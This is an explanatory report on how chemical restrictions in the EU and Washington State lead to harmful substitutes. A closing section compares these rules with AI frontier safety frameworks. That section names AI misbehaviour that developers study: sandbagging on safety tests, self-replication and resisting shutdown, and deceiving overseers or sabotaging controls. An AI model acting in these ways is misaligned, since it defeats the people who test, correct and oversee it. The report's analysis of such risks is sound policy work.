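Two other features of the design can bias the estimated effect in opposite directions. Firms often start replacing a substance before it reaches the authorisation list, and these early reductions fall in the "before" period, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. The comparison substances are also hazardous, and some could serve as replacements for the 36. If firms switched from an authorisation-listed substance to one that was only on the Candidate List, the comparison volumes would rise, and this displacement would make the effect look bigger.

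The same report also uses data on releases to wastewater to assess the Candidate List. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane, an industrial solvent and raw material, fell by about 66 percent between 2011 and 2017, and ECHA considers it plausible that firms cut their use because of the listing. Similar analyses for two groups of detergent-related chemicals gave no robust result. The evidence that the Candidate List alone reduces use is therefore thin, but when ECHA asked firms what had made them start looking for substitutes, the most significant triggers were the Candidate List, the authorisation list and restrictions. The cost of applying for authorisation may explain some of this, since an application to keep using a substance on the authorisation list costs about €200,000 per use.

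Other studies report larger changes but have weaker designs. The other figures below come from *Impact of European chemicals regulation on the industrial use of plasticizers* and the European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation in 2010-2021*.

| Study | Substances followed | Compared with | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHA | 36 on the authorisation list, Sweden, 1992–2016 | 61 on the Candidate List only | 41% lower than expected |
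| *Impact of European chemicals regulation* | 10 of very high concern, Sweden, 2000–2014 | Unregulated substances | About 90% lower, against 20% for the comparison group |
| European Environment Agency | All those needing authorisation, EU, 2010–2021 | Nothing | 45% lower |

The EU-wide fall of 45 percent amounts to about 600 kilotonnes. Adjusting for the different dates when authorisation became compulsory reduces it to about 170 kilotonnes, or 20 percent. Much of the rest may have come from firms that left early, or it may have had nothing to do with the law. Such falls are easy to misattribute. In ECHA's example, European consumption of chromium compounds dropped sharply after some of them joined the Candidate List in late 2010, but Europe was also coming out of a deep recession. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP* (2019)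 found considerable reductions in all four Nordic countries it examined, but warned that the rest of the EU might not have done as well, because Nordic governments have pushed substitution for decades.

Together, these studies make it likely that listing reduces use of the listed substance, perhaps by about half. But apart from the plasticiser study, they measure only the listed substance. They show that the original use *U* fell, but not the displaced share *d* or the relative harm *r*. A 41 percent fall is equally consistent with a switch to soapy water and a switch to a more harmful substance.

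Economists have measured displacement in a neighbouring field, pollution control. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, studied American factories in counties where the Clean Air Act imposed tighter limits on air pollution. The regulated plants increased their emissions to water by 105 percent and their ratio of water to air emissions by 177 percent. Firms also increased air pollution at their other plants in places where the limits did not apply. This is clear evidence of displacement under a rule that named one route of pollution and left another open.

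Even so, the shift from air to water need not mean net harm. Gibson's two figures together imply that air emissions at the regulated plants fell by about a quarter. If a plant had been releasing less than a quarter as much into water as into air, its total emissions by weight still fell even though its water emissions doubled, but whether people were better off depends on who drank the water.

### Four conditions for displacement

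The cases have a common structure. A harmful switch of the bisphenol kind is likely when four things are true:

1. People still want the job done.
2. An unlisted substance can do it in the same equipment.
3. Researchers have tested that substance less than the one it replaces.
4. The property that makes both substances useful also makes them harmful.

When a restriction takes a chemical off the market, the need it served remains. Shops still print receipts, and airports still need foam that puts out fuel fires. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* distinguishes three ways for a firm to respond. It can swap one chemical for another, redesign the product so that something else does the chemical's job, or change the system so that nobody needs the job done. For example, a shop that changes the system by emailing its receipts no longer needs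 the color developer in thermal paper.

Most firms swap one chemical for another because the alternatives are more complicated and may need more investment. For an engineer, the best substitute is usually a close chemical relative, because it melts, dissolves and reacts in much the same way and so works in the existing machines. Sweetman (2020), in *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry*, adds that similar substances take less time to develop. A legal deadline strengthens the preference for them. Dosunmu and colleagues describe time pressure that leads firms to put compliance ahead of innovation. Their evidence comes from interviews and documents, so it shows how people in the field explain their choices but not how common each reason is.

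Another cause is a lack of testing. A purchasing manager comparing a listed substance with an unlisted one sees much more evidence of harm for the listed one. The unlisted one looks safer, but that may be only because regulators and universities spent their money studying the better-known chemical. Firms may also test a replacement only for the harm that raised concern about its predecessor. Dosunmu and colleagues call the result burden-shifting. For example, a firm can pick a substitute that has no effect on hormones and later discover that it damages the liver.

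REACH makes the gap worse, probably unintentionally, by requiring more data as tonnage rises, on the theory that larger volumes mean more exposure. A substance sold at less than one tonne a year needs no registration, and one sold at between one and ten tonnes may lack studies of long-term toxicity or of effects on the unborn. Many low-volume chemicals may replace a single high-volume one. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* points out that each of them can then enter the market with very little assessment. For example, twelve substitutes sold at nine tonnes a year each would replace 108 tonnes of a thoroughly studied substance, and all twelve would stay in the band with the lightest registration requirements.

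These three conditions explain why firms switch to a near-equivalent, but not why the near-equivalent would be harmful. For the harm to carry over, the hazard has to come from the feature that buyers are paying for, as it does in PFAS. The bond between carbon and fluorine is strong enough to resist heat, acid and grease, which makes PFAS useful in products such as raincoats. Bacteria can't break the bond either, so the compounds stay in rivers and in blood. A chemist can shorten the chain or put an oxygen atom in the middle, but any version that keeps the bonds will keep some of the persistence, and a version without them will not work as well.

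Flame retardants have a milder form of the same problem, because the durability that lets them work for years inside a sofa can also make them harmful. The solvents fit this pattern less well. The concern with methylene chloride was cancer, whereas 1-bromopropane damaged workers' nerves, a different hazard that nobody had properly checked for. A substitute is likely to be harmful if it needs the same property that made the original both useful and harmful, but inadequate checking can also lead to a harmful substitute.

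In the formula, lasting demand and an easy fit push *d* towards 1, and a shared hazard pushes *r* towards 1. Without testing, the people making the decision don't know *r*. The restriction causes net harm only if *d* × *r* exceeds 1. If the substitute inherits a hazard of about the same size, total harm stays roughly the same and the restriction is wasted effort.

### A better outcome with plasticisers

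The conditions are only useful if outcomes improve when one of them is absent, which phthalates can help test. Use of five phthalates that need authorisation in the EU, mainly DEHP, fell by 90 percent from 2010 to 2021, according to the European Environment Agency. Demand for soft plastic remained, and substitutes that fit the manufacturing process were available. *Impact of European chemicals regulation* followed 23 heavily used plasticisers in Scandinavia and found that, as expected, regulated phthalates declined while non-phthalate plasticisers increased.

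DINCH, one of the most common new plasticisers, is a very close relative of DINP, one of the eight phthalates that the United States banned from children's products. Both molecules have a ring of six carbon atoms with two long, greasy side chains. DINP's ring is flat and rigid, like benzene's, while DINCH's has extra hydrogen atoms and is buckled. The side chains, which provide much of the softening effect, are the same in both.

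That small change seems to remove much of the hazard while keeping the function. Morales-Grahl and colleagues report that DINCH doesn't act like estrogen or male hormones, though it can disturb the body's production of steroid hormones. Halder, P.V and colleagues (2026), in *Endocrine and cardiovascular consequences of plasticiser exposure*, cite animal studies in which DINCH had no significant effect on behaviour, organ weights or reproduction. Long exposure to high doses, from 300 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, did cause thyroid overgrowth. For a 60-kilogram adult, the lowest of those doses would be 18 grams of DINCH a day, about four teaspoons.

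Halder and colleagues are more concerned. They suggest that DINCH and some other substitutes may disturb the thyroid about as much as phthalates do. Part of their evidence is a computer simulation in which DINCH fits closely into a thyroid hormone receptor. That does not show an effect in people, but it is a reason to run the experiment, and Morales-Grahl and colleagues say there is still little research on how phthalate replacements affect hormones and the developing brain. When manufacturers adopted DINCH, it had been tested less than the phthalates, just as bisphenol S had been tested less than bisphenol A. Despite the same testing gap, the link between usefulness and harm did not hold for DINCH, as far as anyone can tell.

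Present evidence suggests that this was a case of heavy displacement with a relative harm below 1, so total harm fell. The success is provisional, because a single long-term study with bad results would be enough to reclassify it as a failure.

### Close relatives can be safer, and waiting has a price

DINCH also supports manufacturers' common and partly justified reply that chemical similarity proves nothing by itself. Small changes to a molecule can remove an effect. The Food Packaging Forum describes laboratory tests of bisphenol A and 26 alternatives by researchers in Leipzig. Very similar compounds, such as bisphenol AF, activated the estrogen receptor about as strongly as bisphenol A. But adding bulky groups of atoms at certain positions on the rings eliminated the estrogenic activity, probably because the molecule no longer fitted the receptor.

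This is good news about one effect, but the researchers still judged many of the replacements regrettable. It suggests checking whether the chemist changed the part of the substance that causes harm, rather than whether the two substances are related. Where nobody knows which part that is, it seems right to start out suspicious of the replacement. *Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* recommends this for obvious drop-in replacements, because experience shows that they often belong to the same class as the original and may share its problems.

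The other reply is that waiting for a perfect substitute leaves people exposed to the original. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) puts the health costs linked to PFAS in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year. That covers all PFAS exposure, including from contamination that no new rule could remove, so only part of it is due to delay. The European Environmental Bureau's *Europe's bold chemical safety drive is on ice* gives a narrower estimate, attributing at least 98,355 tonnes of chemical pollution to unlawful delays by the European Commission on six files. That figure seems too precise, and it doesn't account for what firms would have used instead. If they had switched to near-equivalents, earlier action would have achieved less than the figure implies, though some of the harm was surely avoidable.

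Suppose a substance does one unit of harm a year. A mediocre substitute that does 0.6 units a year is available now, and a good one that does 0.1 units a year will be available in five years. Each switch to a substitute replaces all use of the previous substance.

| Policy | Harm over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Switch to the mediocre substitute and stay there | 12 |
| Wait five years for the good one | 6.5 |
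| Switch now, then switch again in five years | 4.5 |

Switching to an imperfect substitute and later to a better one is the best outcome, and waiting for the better one is preferable to getting stuck with the imperfect one. The case for accepting an imperfect substitute therefore depends on whether the first switch makes the second harder. A firm can change again at little cost if the substitute goes into the same tank as its predecessor. But if the firm has rebuilt a production line around the substitute, or regulators have marked the problem as solved, the substitute may stay in use for decades. The ranking also assumes that the authorities know how harmful the substitute is. If its relative harm turned out to be 1.5, switching twice would cause 9 units of harm, and waiting would have been the better choice.

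The EU has in effect chosen to wait for a decision on restricting all PFAS as a group. Five countries proposed that restriction in 2023, and the auditors found that nobody had since started any other new PFAS restriction at EU level.

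## Has regulating whole classes of chemicals worked better?

If a law bans every bisphenol, a manufacturer cannot replace bisphenol A with bisphenol S. How well a class restriction works depends on how lawmakers define the class, which they can do by structure, use or hazard.

Washington State defines chemical classes mostly by structure. The Washington Administrative Code's *Acronyms and definitions* defines a PFAS as an organic chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, and an organohalogen as any chemical with a halogen, such as chlorine or bromine, bonded to carbon. A chemist can apply either definition using only the molecule's structure, before any toxicity testing. But structure only roughly predicts harm, so a structural class includes some harmless chemicals and misses harmful ones with different structures.

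The same code defines a flame retardant as a chemical that manufacturers add to a material, or react with it, to retard flames. Because this definition is based on use, it covers any new molecule used for that purpose, but it also covers harmless minerals. Much also depends on what a manufacturer says a chemical is for. Washington does not count an anti-drip chemical as a flame retardant if the product contains other chemicals explicitly for flame retardancy.

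A class can also be defined by a hazard, such as causing cancer. This kind of class fits the purpose of the law best, but a substance joins it only after someone has tested the substance and an authority has accepted the result. Bisphenol S would have stayed outside such a class for most of the years when it was replacing bisphenol A in European receipts.

A rough test of the structural approach is to apply Washington's definitions to substitutions that have already happened.

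| Original and substitute | Class | Is the substitute in the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A to bisphenol S | Bisphenols | Yes |
| PFOS to PFHxS | PFAS | Yes |
| DecaBDE to DBDPE | Organohalogens | Yes |
| TCEP to TCPP | Organohalogens | Yes |
| Methylene chloride to 1-bromopropane | Organohalogens | Yes |
| Trichloroethylene to n-hexane | Organohalogens | No |
| Bisphenol A to Pergafast 201 | Bisphenols | No |
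| DINP to DINCH | Ortho-phthalates | No |

The definitions cover five of the six substitutes that raised serious concern, missing only n-hexane. They do not cover Pergafast 201 or DINCH, which look like improvements so far. This result somewhat overstates how well the class approach works, since these are well-known cases and most predate Washington's definitions. The table also doesn't show which uses the law restricts. Washington's 2023 rule restricts organohalogens as flame retardants in electrical and electronic products, according to *Washington State Adopts First-in-Nation Ban on Bisphenols in Drink Can Liners*, and does not restrict solvents.

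### Washington's rule on drink cans

Under a 2019 law, Washington's Department of Ecology can restrict a class of chemicals in a product, but only if it has found a safer alternative that is feasible and available. In May 2023 it used this power to restrict bisphenols in drink-can linings. The rule defines a bisphenol as a chemical in which one linker atom joins two phenol rings, which are six-carbon rings with an oxygen-hydrogen group attached. The linker and the rings may carry other atoms.

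| Chemical | Linker atom | Additions to the rings | Status in drink cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | Carbon with two methyl groups | None | Banned |
| Bisphenol S | Sulfur with two oxygens | None | Banned |
| Bisphenol F | Carbon with two hydrogens | None | Banned |
| Tetramethyl bisphenol F (TMBPF) | Carbon with two hydrogens | Four methyl groups | Exempt by name |

The rule was supposed to move away from lists, but TMBPF fits its definition, so the department had to exempt that one chemical by name.

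The Washington Administrative Code's *Bisphenols* bans making, selling or distributing drink cans with a bisphenol-based epoxy lining, unless the bisphenol is TMBPF or the can dates from before January 1, 2025. If a laboratory detects a bisphenol other than TMBPF, the department presumes that the lining is illegal unless the manufacturer supplies credible evidence that it isn't. Nobody has to prove that the particular bisphenol is harmful. This is the main practical difference from the EU's Candidate List, where the authorities took years to gather enough evidence on bisphenol S.

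The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Regulatory Determinations Report to the Legislature* (2022) explains how the department judges a class. The department starts with the members that have plenty of data. If these have similar hazards and fail its minimum criteria for "safer", it treats the untested members as potentially hazardous too. Bisphenols A, S, F and AF all failed, as did tetrabromobisphenol A. A member can still be exempted if it passes a stricter test. For this, the department requires more data on the hazards associated with the class, tolerates less suspicion that the chemical causes cancer, reproductive harm or hormone disruption, and rejects anything highly persistent.

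TMBPF met the minimum criteria, but according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Washington State regulating chemicals of concern in food packaging*, the department could not establish that replacing all bisphenols with TMBPF would avoid another regrettable substitution. The department therefore accepted TMBPF only as a leftover building block at less than 100 parts per million. The can rule exempts TMBPF-based linings without repeating that limit.

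Later research has raised doubts about the exemption. *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* (Hwang, Cui and Jeung, 2025) describes how scientists at the paint company Sherwin-Williams found the chemical (TMBPF) by screening bisphenols on a computer for one that would not disrupt hormones. In early tests, TMBPF did not act like estrogen in cells, and female rats tolerated 750 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for 90 days without evident harm.

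Toxicity results for TMBPF have been worse since 2021. In one test on human stem cells, TMBPF killed half the cells at 0.06 micromoles per litre, compared with 10 for bisphenol A. In a yeast test, it blocked the male hormone receptor about 57 times as strongly as bisphenol A. The daughters of mice dosed with TMBPF during pregnancy and nursing developed scarring in their ovaries. But two studies of fat cells contradict each other, and several studies found that negligible amounts of TMBPF leave the linings. It may turn out that TMBPF is fairly hazardous but people swallow very little of it. The exemption would then be defensible because of low exposure rather than low hazard.

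The definition also leaves out BADGE, an ingredient of epoxy glues, paints and coatings. BADGE is bisphenol A with an extra group attached to the oxygen on each ring, so strictly speaking the rings are no longer phenols. Samuels reports in *BPA-free Does Not Mean Bisphenol-free* that BADGE's health effects are similar to those of other bisphenols.

Food cans are exempt from the ban, although manufacturers must report bisphenol-based linings every year. The Puget Sound Institute's *BPA toxicity debate approaches regulatory decisions at both state and federal levels* explains that the alternatives that worked for drink cans did not suit food cans. Bisphenol-free linings for food cans existed, but their makers did not disclose the ingredients, so the department could not check them. A ban might have led canners to use linings nobody had assessed. The department's caution was reasonable, but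 it left bisphenols in food cans.

The rule for receipts is the broadest of the three. Washington has banned thermal paper made in 2026 or later if it contains any intentionally added bisphenol, with no exemption for TMBPF. The department presumes a violation above 200 parts per million. The EU has the same limit, but only for bisphenol A.

The EU has gone further on food packaging. Its 2024 ban on bisphenol A in food-contact materials extends to other bisphenols with similar hormonal effects, as Samuels notes. The ban covers another bisphenol once the EU formally classifies it as having certain serious hazards, including reproductive toxicity and hormone disruption. Coverage therefore depends on both chemical structure and hazard, and an untested bisphenol stays outside the ban until it is classified. In 2022 Germany filed a separate plan to restrict several bisphenols as a group because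 of their effects on wildlife, but withdrew it the next year for revision.

### The EU's attempt to restrict all PFAS

The largest class restriction yet proposed would cover all PFAS because, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*, restricting individual PFAS often leads to replacements that are also hazardous.

Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden filed a notice in July 2021 that they intended to propose a universal PFAS restriction. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* notes that they had already been gathering evidence for more than a year. They submitted the full proposal in 2023, and the public could comment on it from March 22 to September 25 of that year.

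ChemLinked reports that the proposal covers more than 10,000 substances. It would prohibit making, selling or using them on their own, in mixtures or in finished goods. It excludes firefighting foams because the EU restricted PFAS in those separately in October 2025. The five countries proposed giving most users 18 months to stop, with a further five or twelve years for some uses that have no ready alternative.

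Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then had to review the proposal. The Committee for Risk Assessment judges hazards, emissions and risks, and the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis judges costs and alternatives. The risk committee finished on March 2, 2026. It concluded that existing rules were insufficient, and Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that it also found the risks justified restricting the whole group. The committee wanted conditions on any exemption, which CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* lists as management plans for each site, information for buyers along the supply chain, consumer labels and reports of emissions to ECHA.

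The socio-economic committee was more accommodating. Its draft opinion of March 10 supported exemptions for uses that lack alternatives, where the costs and benefits justify them. For some sectors, it reached no view on whether a restriction would be proportionate because the evaluation had not progressed far enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026). After another consultation, the committee adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, almost five and a half years after the notice of intent. It backed a ban with specific exceptions, as Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reported.

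None of this is law yet. The Commission must now draft an amendment to the restriction annex of REACH and is due to present it in 2027. Member states will discuss it and vote in the REACH Committee, and then the European Parliament and the Council can scrutinise it. The final regulation will set the scope, deadlines and exemptions, and may differ from what the committees recommended. Πιτσιλλούδης reported in *Η Κομισιόν εξετάζει νέους περιορισμούς για τα «αιώνια χημικά»* (June 2026) that the Commission was considering a ban in consumer products and a gradual phase-out in industry where alternatives exist.

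The European Court of Auditors found that nobody has started any other new PFAS restriction at EU level in the meantime. This is probably another effect of the long procedure, since officials likely saw little point in starting a restriction on one substance when the class ban would cover it anyway. If the class ban collapsed tomorrow and officials returned at once to single substances, the first new restriction would arrive around the end of 2031, because a restriction usually takes five years.

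Some PFAS regulation has continued. Some member states have passed stricter rules of their own. Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reported in December that the EU had added a group of long-chain PFAS, the carboxylic acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to its separate law on persistent pollutants. This also restricts a class, but a much smaller one.

### Banning by hazard and allowing only essential uses

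The EU normally restricts a substance only after someone shows that a particular use creates an unacceptable risk, which requires data on exposure as well as hazard. A generic hazard-based restriction skips that step for consumer products. If a substance belongs to a given hazard class, companies may not sell it to consumers in the products the rule covers.

REACH already bars the sale to the public of substances that the EU has classified as category 1A or 1B for causing cancer, damaging genes or harming reproduction, and of mixtures that contain more than a set amount of them. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised to extend this method to other hazards, including hormone disruption. The method is attractive because it is fast, since one classification can cover many products. But a nearly equivalent substance without test data has no classification, so it stays on sale.

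The other approach decides whether to allow a chemical based on what it is used for. Governments first used it widely under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying gases. They let makers of asthma inhalers keep using those gases for a time. In 2020 the Commission promised to phase out PFAS except where their use is essential. Its 2024 guidance counts a use as essential only if no acceptable alternative exists and the use is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society.

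Washington asks a similar but narrower question of whether a product needs the chemical's function at all. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Regulatory Determinations* (2022) examines PFAS treatments on furniture and other textiles. These treatments repel water and make fabric easier to clean, but most indoor furnishings do not need to be water-resistant. Where a product does not need the function, a manufacturer can leave the chemical out without replacing it. The report also identifies fabrics that resist stains without treatment, such as wool and polypropylene.

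Allowing a class of chemicals only for essential uses removes the demand for substitutes elsewhere, since a sofa that never needed a PFAS coating doesn't need a replacement coating. However, someone has to decide which uses are essential. Surgical implants and ski wax are easy cases. A waterproof jacket is harder to classify because it may be essential to a trawler crew but merely pleasant for a weekend walker, and both buy it from the same shop.

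The Commission had planned to include both ideas in a full revision of REACH, which it announced in 2020 and postponed several times. In September 2025 its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not present the proposal.

Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026) reports that Roswall argued reopening the law would not help when industry needs certainty and predictability. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) describes growing pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties.

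The Commission intends to amend the annexes of REACH instead, which it can do without a new law. It could still require more data on chemicals sold in small volumes, which would help with substitutes that enter the market almost untested. Changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be under consideration. The consumer ban on carcinogens and similar substances remains in force, and the PFAS restriction can continue because it uses the current procedure.

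### Industry's objections

Chemical companies object most strongly to the idea that one member of a class can represent the rest. The American Chemistry Council, the US industry's trade association, told Washington State that its approach was "overly broad". The council asked for narrower sub-categories and specific registry numbers, so that firms could tell which chemicals the state meant.

Washington's own figures give this objection some support. Its 2022 report lists 15 PFAS with enough data to judge, and 14 of them failed the state's minimum criteria. Those 15 are only about 1 percent of the PFAS that industry makes and uses, and three of them are salts of others on the list. Scientists also tend to test chemicals they already suspect, so the tested members of a class may be worse than the untested ones. The one that passed is a solvent for cleaning electronics and metals, and a firm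 selling it could fairly complain that a class ban treats it the same as PFOA.

For PFAS, a good reply is that the class shares a persistent chemical bond, and every PFAS with an existing hazard assessment scored high or very high for persistence. Washington expected the solvent to fail its stricter test for that reason. If a persistent substance later proves toxic, it is hard to remove from rivers or blood. The department also argues that every PFAS is a perfluorinated acid like PFOA, breaks down into one, or is made using one. Making a non-stick coating can cause pollution even if the coating is harmless in the pan.

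The reply is weaker for bisphenols, because TMBPF belongs to the class but its four methyl groups seem to remove the estrogenic effect. An exemption procedure can deal with such cases if the authority also examines effects other than the one that made the class notorious.

Both sides cite a 2019 report by the US National Academies, *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants*. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) needed to know whether it could assess all of these chemicals together. The Academies concluded that it could not, because the chemicals differed too much in their biological effects, and divided them into 14 subclasses. Within a subclass, regulators can use data on well-studied chemicals to judge those with little or no data.

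Industry takes this as proof that broad classes are unscientific. The Washington State Department of Ecology reads the same report differently and kept organohalogen flame retardants as a single class, quoting the Academies' statement that shared properties, use and combustion products "could define them as a single class for some decision contexts". Washington only had to decide whether a product could do without the class, given a safer alternative, while the federal agency had to estimate risk, which requires knowing what each chemical does in the body and how the effects add up.

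The department's distinction is persuasive but incomplete. Differences between members of a class hardly matter if the alternative is safer than every plausible member, but they matter a great deal if it is safer than only the worst ones, in which case regulating by subclass is better. Subclasses also bring back part of the original problem, because a firm can switch from a chemical in a restricted subclass to one in an unrestricted subclass.

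Industry's second complaint is the loss of useful products. PFAS are in medical devices, semiconductors and protective clothing, and a ban that covers thousands of substances will reach uses that regulators have never examined. The missing assessments for some sectors show that this worry is realistic. Exemptions partly address it, but every exemption also preserves some exposure. Washington's requirement to find a safer alternative before restricting a use protects users better, but it has left food cans unrestricted.

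The third complaint is that a chemical's hazard is different from its risk, which also depends on exposure. A dangerous chemical that nobody touches, breathes or swallows does no harm, and banning it may bring in a substitute to which people are more exposed. Industry can cite bisphenol S in receipts, since very little of it passes through skin, but Washington's receipt ban still covers it.

The department replies that it cannot predict how people will use or discard a product, so it prefers to remove the hazard at the start. It does consider exposure when an alternative is not clearly less hazardous. For instance, it might disregard toxicity by injection in something that nobody would inject. ECHA's risk committee has a more specific answer for PFAS, which it treats as having no safe threshold, so that any release is potentially harmful, according to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026). When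 chemicals accumulate and barely degrade, low exposure today is poor evidence about exposure in fifty years. That argument does not apply to bisphenol A, which the body clears within hours.

### Has exposure fallen?

Class definitions do close the legal gap that allowed the use of bisphenol S. There is much less evidence that they have reduced exposure or harm, mainly because the rules are new. Washington's drink-can ban has applied for less than two years and its receipt ban for eleven months, and the PFAS restriction has not yet taken effect.

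Even if bisphenol A fell clearly in Washington, it would be difficult to credit the can rule. The Can Manufacturers Institute, the industry's trade association, told the state that its members had largely stopped making food cans with bisphenol A linings since 2018. Many drink cans already had the TMBPF lining, according to the Puget Sound Institute's *Voluntary removal of BPA from food cans leaves state regulators*. A convincing study would compare cans or urine samples from Washington with those from a state without a ban, before and after January 2025, and measure TMBPF as well as the banned bisphenols.

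The closest real-world test is Switzerland's ban on two bisphenols in receipt paper, after which most of the market stopped using any bisphenols. But the ban didn't cover the whole class, and the surveys measured chemicals in the paper rather than in people.

Enforcement will also matter. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of EU countries carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. A ban on 10,000 substances gives those countries far more to check. Even perfect compliance would reduce exposure slowly, because PFAS last so long. The Commission estimates that PFAS pollution will cost society €440 billion by 2050 if it continues at current levels, and that cutting releases at the source could save €110 billion of that.

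Whether a class ban works better than a ban on one substance also depends on what users choose outside the class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a single-substance ban, 80 percent of the use moves to a close relative that is 0.9 times as harmful. Then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the original harm remains. Suppose a class ban blocks that move, and 60 percent of the use goes to an unrelated substance instead. If that substance is 0.3 times as harmful as the original, 18 percent of the harm remains. If it is 1.5 times as harmful, 90 percent remains, and the narrower ban would have been better. The switch from trichloroethylene to n-hexane shows that a substitute from a different chemical family is not necessarily safe.

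## Which AI safeguards depend on named risk domains?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks from those models. These frameworks work more like the EU's Candidate List than like a class restriction. For each named risk domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must add stronger safeguards.

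Three of the best-known frameworks are the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google, which makes Gemini; and the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's successive versions on its website.

Governments have added two more lists. The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All three companies have signed. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for "catastrophic risks".

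| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.3 (May 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) | July 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Manipulation of people | No | No | Exploratory | Yes | No |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | No |
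| Loss of control over a model | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's list is the oldest of the five and probably the next to change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite on August 18 because the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still rating new models in the same three categories in November. The Anthropic and Google versions in the table were the newest as of July 2026.

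Only biological and chemical weapons appear on all five lists. Two lists that name the same domain can still cover different risks, depending on their wording. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The same attack falls outside that definition if a criminal directs the model through it step by step.

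The companies also set different thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate takes one year. OpenAI's top threshold is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but a model could easily reach one company's threshold and stay below the equivalent threshold at the other.

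### How a domain gets on a list

OpenAI divides worrying abilities into two groups. Tracked Categories have thresholds and mandatory safeguards, and Research Categories are areas the company is still studying. An ability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
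3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Criminals could plausibly use AI-written messages to defraud people on a new scale, and the losses might eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Fraud would still probably fail the fifth test, however large the total, because the losses would build up over years and banks could respond along the way.

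The second test keeps out risks that nobody understands well enough to measure. A nuclear weapon would clearly meet the test of severity, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to the Research Categories in April 2025. One reason was that building a bomb still requires fissile material and specialized equipment. The other was that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

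The same thing happened to autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown. OpenAI considered the threat models for it too immature for a Tracked Category. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, and how.

| Research Category | The concern | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, with no human directing it | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model has crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category |
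| Sandbagging | A model performs differently in safety tests than in real use | Tests that overcome this, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | A model survives and spreads on its own | Making it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its overseers or sabotages controls | Safeguards that withstand this, if the model has crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category |
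| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone make or obtain such a weapon | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

Two of these responses apply only to models that are already dangerous in a listed domain. If testers found that a model was good at deceiving its overseers, the framework would not require stronger safeguards unless the model had also crossed a threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

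A lack of knowledge keeps substances off the REACH lists too, because REACH requires proof of a hazard. OpenAI sets a lower standard by requiring only a plausible path to harm, even if nobody has been hurt yet. But OpenAI also requires a test for the ability in question. For decades, toxicologists have had standard tests for whether a chemical causes cancer or persists in the environment, while AI developers often have to invent their tests.

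A Research Category comes with more obligations than a place in the EU's queue for chemical evaluation, where bisphenol S waited while factories adopted it. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for each category and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, but it sets no deadline for this work.

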